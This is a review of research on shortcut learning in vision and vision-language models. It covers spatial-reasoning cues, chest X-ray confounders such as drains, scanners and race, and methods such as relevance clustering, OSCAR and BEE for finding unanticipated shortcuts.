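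Distance was the least coherent axis in every model. Its coherence was 0.052 in NVILA, 0.104 after 2 million extra questions and 0.182 in RoboRefer. Min and colleagues also found that, across models, distance coherence in SpatialTunnel correlated with accuracy on conflict photographs, at 0.759 for EmbSpatial-Bench and 0.804 for CV-Bench-3D. Coherence and accuracy were measured on different images, so quirks of one benchmark can't easily explain the correlation.

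### Does the index measure the shortcut?

Those two correlations are for coherence, not the entanglement index. If the index measured reliance on height, models with a higher index should lose more accuracy on conflict photographs. But in the published figures for 16 models, the correlation between the index and the accuracy gap on EmbSpatial-Bench is 0.03, even though both come from the same benchmark.

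A low index can have more than one cause. The original Molmo has a lower index than RoboRefer (0.279 against 0.362) but is far less accurate on conflict photographs (34.9% against 59.7%). A model with no consistent direction for distance would have an index near zero, because its average "far" vector would be mostly noise.

Coherence does better, but it may reflect general skill at judging distance more than resistance to the shortcut. In the same 16 models, distance coherence on EmbSpatial-Bench correlates at 0.80 with accuracy on conflict photographs and at 0.92 with accuracy on consistent ones. All 16 are versions of three original models, so they provide much less independent evidence than 16 unrelated models would.

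A high index can also be misleading, because farther objects tend to be higher in the photographs. In EmbSpatial-Bench, the correlation between being farther and being higher is about 0.70 if unclear cases count as zero. If a model represented height and distance equally strongly along perpendicular directions, whichever one the question asked about, its average "far" vector would be the distance direction plus 0.70 times the height direction. That vector has a cosine of 0.57 with the height direction, so the index would be about 0.57, similar to NVILA's, even though the model keeps the two properties separate. The same mixing affects a difference of class means in Waterbirds. Calculating the index in SpatialTunnel, or giving consistent and conflict photographs equal weight, would avoid it.

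The wording of the questions may also contribute. A lamp is usually above a table, so a model can guess this without using the image. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, replaced photographs with a plain grey image to see which answers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B depended on the picture. On questions about above and below, its accuracy was 58.5% with the photograph and 59.6% with the grey image, although a probe could predict the correct answer 94.1% of the time. Strengthening the model's vertical direction raised its accuracy by about 21 points with the photograph and 19 points with the grey image, but the improvement came from a general tendency to answer "above". Recalculating the entanglement index with grey images would show how much of it comes from the words alone.

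### The projection and the answer on the same images

SpatialTunnel could support a stronger test. A researcher would fit a distance direction in scenes where height doesn't predict distance, then move one object from the floor to the ceiling without changing its distance. They would record how much this changes the representation's projection onto the direction and the log-odds of the answer. A second edit would change the object's distance but keep its height in the image. If height changes both the projection and the answer, the researcher can restore the projection to its value before the edit to measure how much of height's effect on the answer passes through the direction.

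Zou and Marttinen averaged the activations of the patches covering each object in a question, then subtracted one object's average from the other's. They trained a probe on these differences to identify the closer object, using rendered scenes where neither height in the image nor size predicted which object was closer. When height was misleading, the probe's direction identified the closer object in 99.0% of scenes for Qwen3-VL-8B, but the model's answer was right in only 42.8%.

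So Qwen3-VL-8B has a direction that tracks distance even when height is misleading, and height must affect its answers by some other route. This differs from the entanglement that Min and colleagues describe, but the two teams took activations from different places. Min and colleagues measured at the end of the question, where Zou and Marttinen's probes could barely identify the closer object in rendered scenes. Low distance coherence at that position doesn't mean that the model lacks the information elsewhere.

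The depth direction also depends on the picture. It was right 82.6% of the time on real photographs where height in the image was a misleading cue to distance, but only 40.3% of the time when Zou and Marttinen replaced the photographs with a grey image.

They then tested whether strengthening the direction would change the model's answer. If the projection indicated that object A was closer, they added a step along the direction to A's patches and subtracted the same step from B's. The procedure never used the correct answer for the image being tested. In rendered scenes where height was misleading, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 42.8% to 71.4%. The gain in real photographs was smaller, from 75.0% to 80.6%, and Gemma-4-31B's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 47.2%.

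Like other steering results, these show that the answer can depend on the direction in some models, but not how much of an ordinary image's effect on the answer depends on it. Zou and Marttinen also changed height gradually and found that the answers changed gradually too. Recording the projection onto the depth direction at every step would show whether the answer changes while the projection stays the same.

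### Editing the position code

A vision transformer processes a patch in much the same way wherever it lies in the image. To keep track of location, it gives each patch a *position code*, a set of numbers that depends on the patch's row and column. In *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed these codes but not the pixels. In an image with W columns of patches, they gave the patches in column w the code for column W − 1 − w, so the leftmost patches received the code for the far right. They then compared the model's answer with its answer to a real mirror image.

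With the edit, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer matched its answer to the mirror image on 93.2% of 383 questions about left and right, compared with 8.6% without the edit. The results were similar for Qwen3-VL-4B (89.6%) and InternVL3-2B (84.3%). The language part of each model has its own position numbers, but mirroring those changed very few answers.

Part of this effect is disruption, because with only two options, any disturbance that changes the answer produces the opposite one. Cui and colleagues therefore also shuffled the columns at random. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed the answer more often than shuffles that preserved it, by 19 to 31 percentage points, so the order matters. But even the order-preserving shuffles changed 17% to 44% of the answers, depending on the model.

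They used the same method to look for the height cue in CV-Bench-3D. Mirroring the rows changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's distance answers, while mirroring the columns changed 19.7%. Row mirroring changed 51.0% of the answers that had followed the rule "higher means farther", but only 17.2% of those that had gone against it. Shuffling the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the model's use of height seems to depend on an intact row code. The pattern did not appear in EmbSpatial-Bench, where mirroring the rows changed 55.6% of the answers that followed the rule and 53.6% of the others.

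Cui and colleagues conclude that the models use height but don't overuse it. In the clear cases in CV-Bench-3D, the higher object is farther 84.9% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it as the farther one equally often. However, a model can match this rate and still choose the higher object in the wrong photographs. The smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the higher object 81.6% of the time. If it had done so regardless of the photograph, it would have been right on about 18% of the cases where the higher object is nearer. It was right on 54.7% of them, so it handled some of these exceptions correctly but still missed nearly half.

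## What have these tests found in medical images?

Many of the shortcut cues in medical images come from how the hospital took the image or how it was already treating the patient. Some are hard to spot, even for a radiologist.

### Where the cues come from

For the best chest X-ray, the patient stands upright and the beam passes from back to front (a posteroanterior or PA view). If the beam passes from front to back (an anteroposterior or AP view), the heart looks too large relative to the chest. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that a PA view also suggests the patient is in better health. For both reasons, a direction for "enlarged heart" could track the view.

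Treatment also leaves traces in X-rays. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. X-rays that show a drain are therefore more likely to be labeled "pneumothorax". But the drain is usually there because somebody has already diagnosed the condition, so a model that detected only drains would be useless for finding new cases.

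The make of scanner can also predict disease. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, used PadChest, a collection of X-rays from a hospital in Alicante, Spain. Two makes of scanner supplied almost equal numbers of training images, but 219 of the 248 pneumothorax cases came from one of them. Images from the other make have a letter "R" in the corner, so the absence of this marker also predicts pneumothorax. Exposure settings and image processing add further cues, because they change brightness and contrast across the whole image and may vary with the machine, the ward and the patient's build.

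### COVID-19 and the hospital

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when test kits were scarce, researchers tried to diagnose the disease from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021) that such classifiers were less accurate at hospitals outside their training data. According to *AI pitfalls and what not to do*, a review of bias in medical AI, COVID-19 models had learned to recognise which institution an image came from.

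A drop in accuracy at a new hospital suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it. The drop might also have another cause, such as patients who are less ill or a hospital that applies the label differently. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also used edited images and counterfactual images made by a generative network. These showed that the models relied on cues outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark the left or right side of the body.

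### Predicting race from X-rays

Radiologists generally believe they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On X-rays, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.99 (0.5 is chance), even on datasets from other hospitals.

The team then looked for an explanation. They measured how well various candidates predicted race without the image:

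| Candidate | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.65 |

None performed nearly as well as the networks, whose performance was about the same among patients of similar body-mass index and among patients with no disease finding.

Degrading the images didn't remove the effect either. AUROC stayed above 0.95 at 160 × 160 pixels, and prediction remained better than chance at 4 × 4. AUROC was 0.74 to 0.80 on noisy images and 0.64 to 0.72 on blurred ones. Prediction from one ninth of the image was usually almost as good as from the whole image. Networks trained on only the fine detail still succeeded when no anatomy was recognisable.

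Gichoya and colleagues conclude in their summary that proxies don't explain the result, but their discussion more cautiously allows that a combination of features could be partly responsible. This caution is justified because weak cues can add up. If each cue follows a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 42 independent cues with an AUROC of 0.60 would together reach 0.95. The table rules out a handful of clinical variables, but X-rays have many other properties that nobody measured.

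The degradation tests are good evidence against a local cue, such as a text marker in one corner, but much weaker evidence against exposure or processing, which affect the whole image and would still be detectable after cropping. To check for differences between sites, the researchers trained networks on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment, and the networks could still predict race. But the view, framing and exposure can differ from patient to patient on one machine. Average pixel brightness in different tissues predicted race no better than chance, but this tests only one simple property of exposure.

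*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) tested the acquisition explanation more directly by varying image properties that depend on how a hospital takes and processes the x-ray. These properties influenced the predictions of race and explained part of the effect. Correcting for them also reduced underdiagnosis bias. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines underdiagnosis as wrongly declaring a patient healthy, and the bias is that this happens more often in some groups than in others.

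Lotter's result is compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' measurements. It contradicts only the stronger conclusion that no imaging-related proxy is involved. Even when none of the tested proxies explains a model's predictions, the cue may be something that wasn't tested.

The cause of the rest of the effect is still unclear. Anatomy could contribute, and so could acquisition properties that nobody has varied yet. The cause is hard to identify partly because self-reported race is a social category, not a structure in the body. An X-ray cannot show it directly, so any successful predictor must use properties that correlate with it.

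### Does disease prediction use patient characteristics?

The practical concern for hospitals is that a model trained to detect disease might use the same information that lets a model predict race.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) looked for such information in a foundation model, a large pretrained model that others adapt to their own tasks, in *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*. They analysed its activations for 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients. They reduced the activations to a few dimensions, then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the projections were distributed differently for patients of different sexes or races. This test measures the largest gap between the percentages of two groups that fall below the same value. They then compared the differences with how well the model detected disease in each group.

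The test can find directions that separate patient groups, but a significant result may reflect a small difference. With 10,000 independent images per group, a gap of about two percentage points is enough to be significant. The groups may also differ in how common a disease is, which would shift their projections onto a pure disease direction. If the model also performs worse at diagnosis in the same groups, a link is more plausible, but this doesn't show that the model uses race or sex to diagnose disease.

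In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) made a similar criticism of research by Glocker's team and tried to measure use separately from encoding. They computed activations from six pretrained models for 230,697 X-rays from a Boston hospital and fitted linear classifiers for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. For each of 24 patient attributes, they subtracted the part of the activation that the attribute predicted linearly, fitted the classifiers again, and recorded how much the classifiers' AUROC fell.

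| Attribute | AUROC of a probe for the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The activations encoded sex far more clearly than heart failure, but removing the information about sex barely changed the classifier's performance. Across all attributes and findings, the strength of the association between attribute and finding in the hospital's records explained about half of the variation in how much performance fell. So a classifier seems to depend on an attribute mainly when it helps predict the finding in the training data.

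The larger fall for heart failure may not indicate a shortcut, because heart failure often causes an enlarged heart and fluid in the chest, and subtracting it probably removes some of the medical evidence as well. The small fall for race is also hard to interpret, because the method removes only linear information. A small neural network could still identify race from what remained, with an AUROC of 0.91. When the researchers tried a nonlinear removal method on five attributes, sex and race again had the smallest effects. Because the team fitted new classifiers after each removal, the results show how well a classifier can perform on the remaining activations, not whether an existing diagnostic model uses the removed attribute.

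Kim and colleagues also found that performance differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, far more than the 0.0015 lost by removing race. DINOv2 tied for the greatest dependence on race but had the smallest gap between groups. Kim and colleagues attribute the gaps to differences in how common the findings are in each group. By contrast, in a study reported by MIT News (2024), the models that best predicted demographics had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance. The researchers took this to suggest that the models were using "demographic shortcuts". A comparison across models can't establish this, since something else about a model might both make it encode race more clearly and widen the gap. Kim and colleagues' removal test is more direct, but their data come from one hospital, where knowing a patient's race added little to the prediction of most findings.

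### Comparing attribution profiles

A dataset can make a demographic cue much more useful for predicting a disease. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, created an extreme case with CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays. They selected 10,000 training images so that, in all but 50, patients with fluid around the lungs were women and patients without it were men.

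Their method, OSCAR, looks for a shortcut by comparing where different networks find their evidence:

1. Train one network to detect the disease on the skewed data, another to detect it on balanced data, and a third to predict sex.
2. For each test image, use an attribution method to estimate how much each region contributed to each network's answer, and rank the regions.
3. Take each region's median rank across all images, which gives one profile per network.
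4. Compute the partial correlation between the skewed network's profile and the sex network's profile, controlling for the balanced network's profile.

A high value means the skewed network resembles the sex network in ways that the disease task alone doesn't explain. For ResNet-50, the value was 0.90 to 0.92, depending on how the researchers divided the image. It fell towards zero as they added more exceptions to the training data. In brain scans with a similar link between sex and Alzheimer's disease, the value was 0.89.

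Probes alone would not have revealed this difference. A linear probe predicted sex from the skewed ResNet-50's activations with an AUROC of 0.924, and from the balanced one's with 0.909. The gap was larger in a second architecture, InceptionV3 (0.877 and 0.758). The skewed ResNet-50 classified only about 26% of images correctly in its worst combination of sex and disease, so its predictions evidently depended on something related to sex. Yet removing the sex direction from the skewed networks didn't affect their classification performance. The networks probably used the cue through other directions, so the removal test would have wrongly suggested that they didn't rely on it.

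OSCAR's profiles are less useful for repairing a network when the cue is spread out. Achara and colleagues reduced the weight of the regions OSCAR had linked to the shortcut. In celebrity portraits, where the cue to gender was concentrated in the lower face, ResNet-50's accuracy in the worst group rose from 21% to 75%. On the X-rays, ResNet-50's accuracy in the worst group rose only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the cue to sex may be the shadow of breast tissue, which covers much of the image.

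The method also depends on its attribution maps, which can be misleading. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs, some with a translucent watermark. The watermark appeared on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats in one version of the training data, on half of each in another, and on none in a third. Networks trained on the first version clearly used the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

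But all five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, much as a simple edge detector would. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance the maps gave to that area, while what the network had learned during training explained at most 3%. A map that highlights a text marker on an X-ray is therefore poor evidence that the model relies on the marker.

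This problem should affect OSCAR less than it affects a single map. All three networks receive the same test images, so controlling for the balanced network should remove much of the effect of conspicuous edges. The correlation also changed with the training data, which conspicuous edges can't explain. However, OSCAR's significance test probably overstates the correlation's significance, because it shuffles the regions as if they were independent. Neighbouring regions have similar values because the main attribution method produces a coarse map and enlarges it.

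### Chest drains

Chest drains are easier to study because people can see them. Pedersen and colleagues cite an earlier network whose AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. They looked for the same cue in MedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images, by fitting 17 probes at successive depths of its frozen ResNet-50.

The last probe's AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without. This small gap is weak evidence about how much the probe relies on drains, because the researchers also divided the images without pneumothorax by drain. A probe that detected only drains would therefore have scored about 0.5 in both groups.

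Pedersen and colleagues also measured each probe's confidence, or how far its predicted probability was from 0.5. Earlier research with artificial cues had found that confidence rose in early layers when the cue was noise across the whole image, and in late layers when it was a small coloured square. In MedCLIP, confidence stayed low until the thirteenth of 16 blocks and then rose, mostly for images with pneumothorax. Pedersen and colleagues see this as a sign of a local shortcut such as a drain. But the late rise could come from the disease itself, because the edge of a collapsed lung is also a local feature and confidence rose for pneumothorax images with and without drains.

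Label errors and small samples add to the uncertainty. An automatic classifier had labeled whether the images without pneumothorax showed a drain. When the team inspected five images, three had a drain despite the label "no drain". In the PadChest scanner comparison, the test set had only four pneumothorax cases from one make of scanner.

Kale and Bajwa (2026) provide clearer evidence in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*. They asked vision-language models whether X-rays showed a pneumothorax, and fitted linear probes to the last layer's activations at the point where the models answer. The table gives the percentage of 432 pneumothorax cases that each model detected and the AUROC of its probe on three sets of images. The first two sets come from ChestX-ray14, which Pedersen and colleagues used for their drain analysis. The third is SIIM-ACR,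 in which radiologists outlined every pneumothorax.

| Model | Cases detected | Probe, all cases | Probe, cases without drains | Probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

All four probes did much worse on pneumothorax cases without drains, so the "pneumothorax direction" partly tracks the drain. Two of them did worse than guessing. Kale and Bajwa excluded drains only from the pneumothorax cases, so some of the healthy lungs used for comparison may still have had drains. A probe that responds to drains would rank those images above the pneumothorax cases. The figures are uncertain because there were only 92 pneumothorax cases without drains, and a model had classified them as drain-free.

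Removing the drain direction changed the probes' AUROC by at most 0.067, far less than the drop of about 0.19 that MedGemma and Lingshu showed on cases without drains. The activations may encode drains along several directions, or drains may occur alongside other cues, such as an AP view. Pneumothoraces without drains may also be smaller and harder to detect.

Kale and Bajwa consider SIIM-ACR decisive because its labels can't refer to a lung that has already recovered. This is a strong argument that the labels are right, but a patient can have a drain and a remaining pneumothorax at the same time, so the probe could still be using drains. A more direct test would erase the drain from an X-ray without changing the lung, then measure both the projection and the model's answer. The sham edit would erase and repaint a similar strip of chest where there is no drain.

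The two models that detected no cases answered "no" every time, even though their activations contained information about pneumothorax. A probe's results can therefore differ greatly from a model's readout, and a drain shortcut in the probe would not explain why these models fail.

### Concepts that attribution maps can't locate

An attribution map can highlight a drain, but it cannot show well that a model relies on the overall brightness of an image. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) use brightness as an example in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* to explain why they test directions instead of pixels, although their experiments concern other cues.

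They begin with a list of up to 20,000 words. A model similar to CLIP scores how well each word matches each image. For each word, a linear regression then finds the direction in the tested model's activations that best predicts those scores. As in TCAV, they calculate how a small step along the direction would affect the answer, such as the log-probability of "malignant". They repeat this on resampled images and correct for the number of words tested.

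To check the method, they trained a vision-language model, OpenFlamingo-4B, on simple drawings in which one feature made the answer "positive" less likely. In the images used for the analysis, the same feature usually accompanied that answer. Their method correctly found that the feature's effect was negative in 92% of 60 cases, while correlating the feature with the model's output gave the right sign in only 18%. The method failed for positional features, such as top or bottom, so it might also miss a marker in the corner of an X-ray.

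They then asked a smaller OpenFlamingo model whether skin lesions were malignant. Two of the concepts that raised the probability of "malignant" were "tattoo" and "purpura" (purple spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The images that scored highest on both had blue or purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. These concepts mattered for darker skin whether or not the prompt included example diagnoses, but for lighter skin only without the examples.

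The researchers tested this by adding four purple dots to generated pictures of skin without lesions, and the model's answers changed exactly as predicted. In further tests on OpenFlamingo-4B, a background showing a face or scalp lowered the probability of "malignant". On chest X-rays, a concept called "wiring" picked out pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, but the researchers didn't test it by editing the images.

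The dots are convincing evidence that purple marks can affect the model's answer. Dots of another colour would have been a useful sham edit, because any unfamiliar spot on the skin might change the answer. Recording the projection onto the "purpura" direction, as well as the answer, would show whether that direction responds to ink.

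## How can a shortcut direction be found when nobody has guessed the cue?

Correlating a projection with brightness, or editing a chest drain out of an X-ray, only helps a researcher who already suspects brightness or drains. Some shortcuts rely on cues that few people would think to test. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs of people, animals, vehicles and other objects. About a fifth of the horse photographs carried a small text tag naming the picture's source, which nobody had noticed. One classifier, of a type older than today's neural networks, relied mainly on this tag to recognise horses, yet its test accuracy was excellent.

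Several methods search for shortcut cues that nobody has guessed in advance. They return a group of images, a phrase or a direction, and a person then has to work out what it stands for.

### Clustering relevance maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag with layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method. It starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, giving each unit a share, called its relevance, in proportion to its contribution. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit whose relevance is 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total stays the same at every layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the class score. Together they form a map of the regions the classifier relied on.

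Nobody can inspect thousands of maps, so Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped them automatically, a procedure they call spectral relevance analysis. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe the steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every image of one class, and shrink the maps to save time and reduce noise.
2. Calculate the similarity of each pair of maps, for example as exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Set it to zero unless the maps are near neighbours.
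3. Put the similarities in a matrix S and compute L = I − D⁻¹S, where D is a diagonal matrix of the row totals of S.
4. Take the eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. They give each image a short list of numbers, which an ordinary clustering method can group.
5. Look at the images and maps in each cluster.

The eigenvalues also suggest how many clusters there are. If four maps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two clusters. If all four maps are equally similar to each other, the eigenvalues are 0, 1.33, 1.33 and 1.33, and the jump after the first indicates one cluster.

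For the horse photographs, the procedure produced four clusters. In one, the relevance was on the horse and rider. In another, it was on wooden hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding. In the other two, it was on the source tag, with upright photographs in one cluster and wide photographs in the other. A single cue can therefore appear as two clusters, presumably because its position in the map differs between upright and wide photographs.

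Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the images, which greatly weakened the classifier's evidence for "horse" but hardly affected a neural network trained for the same task. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The neural network had its own shortcut. It accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the borders of the others. In aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. An inspection of maps from all 20 classes had missed this, but the clustering exposed it, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

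Pixel-level relevance maps can't easily separate a texture from a colour cast over the same area. Delzer and Bender recommend clustering relevance at a deeper layer in such cases, because different units there may respond to the two cues.

### Principal components within a class

Another way to find a hidden cue is to ask what makes a class score vary among images of the same class. Apart from a constant, a class score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last activation, and the terms of that sum are the *class-weighted features*:

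ψ = (w₁h₁, w₂h₂, …)

The researcher collects these for all the images of one class and applies principal component analysis. For a component v, the contribution to an image's score is

contribution = (v₁ + v₂ + …) × (v · (ψ − ψ_average))

The contributions of all components add up to the difference between the image's score and the class average. The researcher then looks at the images with the highest and lowest contributions for each large component.

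In the two-number Waterbirds example, suppose the readout weighs both numbers equally, much as linear discriminant analysis does. Among waterbirds, the second number varies more than the first (a variance of 2.71 compared with 1) because it also follows the background. The first principal component of the waterbird images is therefore the background, even though nobody labelled it. The background is easy to find here because the bird type is the same in all of these images.

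This advantage disappears if every waterbird is on water, because the background then adds no variation and both numbers have a variance of 1. The method also picks up legitimate variation, such as the bird's pose or how much of it is visible, so someone has to check what a large component represents before calling it a shortcut.

### Reading the classifier's weights

A model that places images and text in the same space, as CLIP does, can give a direction a name. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, use this to find shortcuts in the weights of a classifier. Their method, BEE, has six steps:

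1. Use CLIP's activation for each class name, such as "landbird", as the starting weights for that class.
2. Train these weights on the labelled images.
3. Have a captioning model describe the images, and extract key phrases from the captions.
4. Use a language model and a database of word meanings to remove phrases that name members of a class.
5. Score every remaining phrase for every class.
6. Sort the smoothed scores and keep those above the point where the curve drops farthest below a straight line between its ends.

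For a class with trained weights w_k and a phrase with text activation c, the score is

score = w_k · c − the smallest w · c for any class

The subtraction removes phrases that suit every class equally. Suppose training ends with weights (0.8, 0.6) for waterbirds and (0.8, −0.6) for landbirds. The phrase "lake", at (0, 1), has similarities of 0.6 and −0.6, so it scores 1.2 for waterbirds. The phrase "outdoor photo", at (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.8 with both and scores zero.

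BEE needs no conflict images, because the direction for "lake" comes from CLIP's text side, which learned it from other data.

Păduraru and colleagues tested the proposals on a version of CLIP trained further on ImageNet. BEE had linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". They generated 1,000 images from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl" and another 1,000 from "firemen and a peafowl". The model recognised the peafowl in 100% of the first set but only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of the second set "fire truck". They report that the images showed no fire trucks.

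The effect is large, but the two sets of images differ in more than the firemen. The second prompt probably also makes the bird smaller and changes the scene. In another test, the plain prompt described a Mexican hairless dog, and the altered one added a man reading a newspaper in a chair with the dog in his lap. Accuracy fell from 47.5% to 0.9%, and the model classified 36.6% of the altered images as "crossword". A useful comparison would keep the man and the chair but replace the newspaper with a plate or a blanket.

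They also added BEE's phrases to the text prompts that CLIP uses to classify images without further training. On Waterbirds, accuracy in the worst group rose from 35.2% to 50.3%, slightly above the 48.1% from two earlier methods. On the CelebA portraits, it rose only from 72.8% to 73.1%, and average accuracy fell from 87.7% to 85.7%. The gains show that some of the phrases describe useful context, but not that the trained classifier had relied on it, because this test used CLIP's own predictions.

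BEE is meant to track how training shifts the weights, but its score uses only the final weights. The name "waterbird" is probably close to "water" before any training, so "water" could score highly even if training added nothing. Subtracting the same score computed with the starting weights would isolate the shift.

BEE can also only propose cues that the captions mention, and a captioning model is unlikely to describe blue padding, a scanner's contrast setting or a small source tag.

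### Probing the errors

If a classifier relies partly on the background, its mistakes should often occur where the background is misleading. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, search for shortcuts by asking which parts of the activation would have to change to correct each mistake. They need the correct class of each image but no labels for the cue. For the class "waterbird", the procedure is:

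1. Take the images that the classifier calls waterbirds, cut them into patches and compute the patches' activations.
2. Approximate each activation as a sum of a few *concept vectors*, using only positive amounts of each. This is called non-negative matrix factorisation. The researchers used ten vectors per class.
3. Collect the waterbirds that the classifier missed and the landbirds that it called waterbirds.
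4. Change each of these activations in the direction that most reduces the error: h' = h − d∇L, where L is the classifier's loss for the correct answer and d is the step size.
5. Express h and h' in terms of the concept vectors, and note which concepts are present in each.
6. Calculate each concept's bias score:

bias score = ½ × (share of missed waterbirds that gain the concept + share of false waterbirds that lose it)

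Both shares are net of changes in the opposite direction. If 14 of 20 missed waterbirds gain a "sea" concept and 10 of 20 false waterbirds lose it, with no opposite changes, the score is ½ × (0.70 + 0.50) = 0.60. Vitry and colleagues flag concepts that score above 0.55.

They then subtracted the flagged concepts from the activations of new images, without retraining, and compared this with subtracting the same number of random concepts. The table shows averages over ten runs.

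| | Waterbirds, overall | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, overall | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 82.1% | 45.9% | 95.3% | 43.4% |
| Flagged concepts removed | 86.4% | 63.8% | 94.9% | 53.8% |
| Random concepts removed | 84.8% | 43.7% | 94.1% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, removing the flagged concepts helped the worst group, but removing random concepts did not. Removing random concepts still produced more than half of the gain in overall accuracy, so that gain is poor evidence that the search found the shortcut. The comparison is much less certain on CelebA because the results of random removals varied so much (a standard error of 17.9 points in the worst group).

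The bias score depends on why the classifier makes mistakes. Vitry and colleagues took activations from just before the final classification, where the remaining calculation is linear. With two classes, the step that corrects the mistake therefore points in the same direction for every missed waterbird, towards the features the classifier uses as evidence for waterbirds. These include the bird's own features, which the method avoids flagging only if they are already present in the missed images. If the classifier had instead missed waterbirds because they were tiny or half hidden, the step would add bird features, and the method could flag the bird itself as a shortcut.

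A very accurate classifier also leaves few mistakes to study. Vitry and colleagues suggest looking for more mistakes in images chosen because they are difficult or come from a different source.

### Several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR, the method that compared attribution profiles from three networks in chest X-rays, averages over a whole dataset, which can hide a cue that affects only some images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups for Auditing Vision Model* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to single images.

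For each image, one map shows the regions that the network under investigation and the sensitive-attribute network rank similarly, after controlling for the balanced network. A second map swaps the roles of the sensitive-attribute and balanced networks. Non-negative matrix factorisation sorts these pairs of maps into eight recurring patterns, called *shortcut groups*.

In CelebA, the ten portraits that best matched one pattern were 90% male and 80% blond, and a vision transformer misclassified nine of them. That error rate is higher than is typical, because Achara and colleagues chose to display the two patterns with the most errors. In a separate, more convincing test, they estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. Across five datasets, the riskiest 20% of images contained well over 20% of the errors.

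The method finds where a shortcut appears and whom it affects, but someone must already suspect the attribute. It also needs a good reference network. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, ResNet-50's accuracy differed by 40 points between its best and worst groups after skewed training, and by 28 points even after balanced training. Using the balanced network as the reference may therefore hide part of the shortcut. The maps also need careful reading, since a region can count as shared because both networks ranked it unusually *low*.

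### Tests with planted shortcuts

Researchers can check whether a search method works by planting a shortcut themselves. Delzer and Bender did this with small datasets, because medical researchers often have few images. Their planted cues included background brightness in a task of judging a small square's brightness, and watermark opacity in a task of recognising smiles. The cue was gender for recognising blond hair, and each hospital's typical colouring for recognising cancer in tissue images. They also used microscope images of ovarian follicles, in which size was a natural shortcut.

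Each dataset except the follicles had 800 training and 200 validation images. In one version, the cue agreed with the class 98% of the time, which left only eight training images and two validation images for each combination of class and cue that broke the pattern. With two images, a group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is almost useless for choosing between repair methods.

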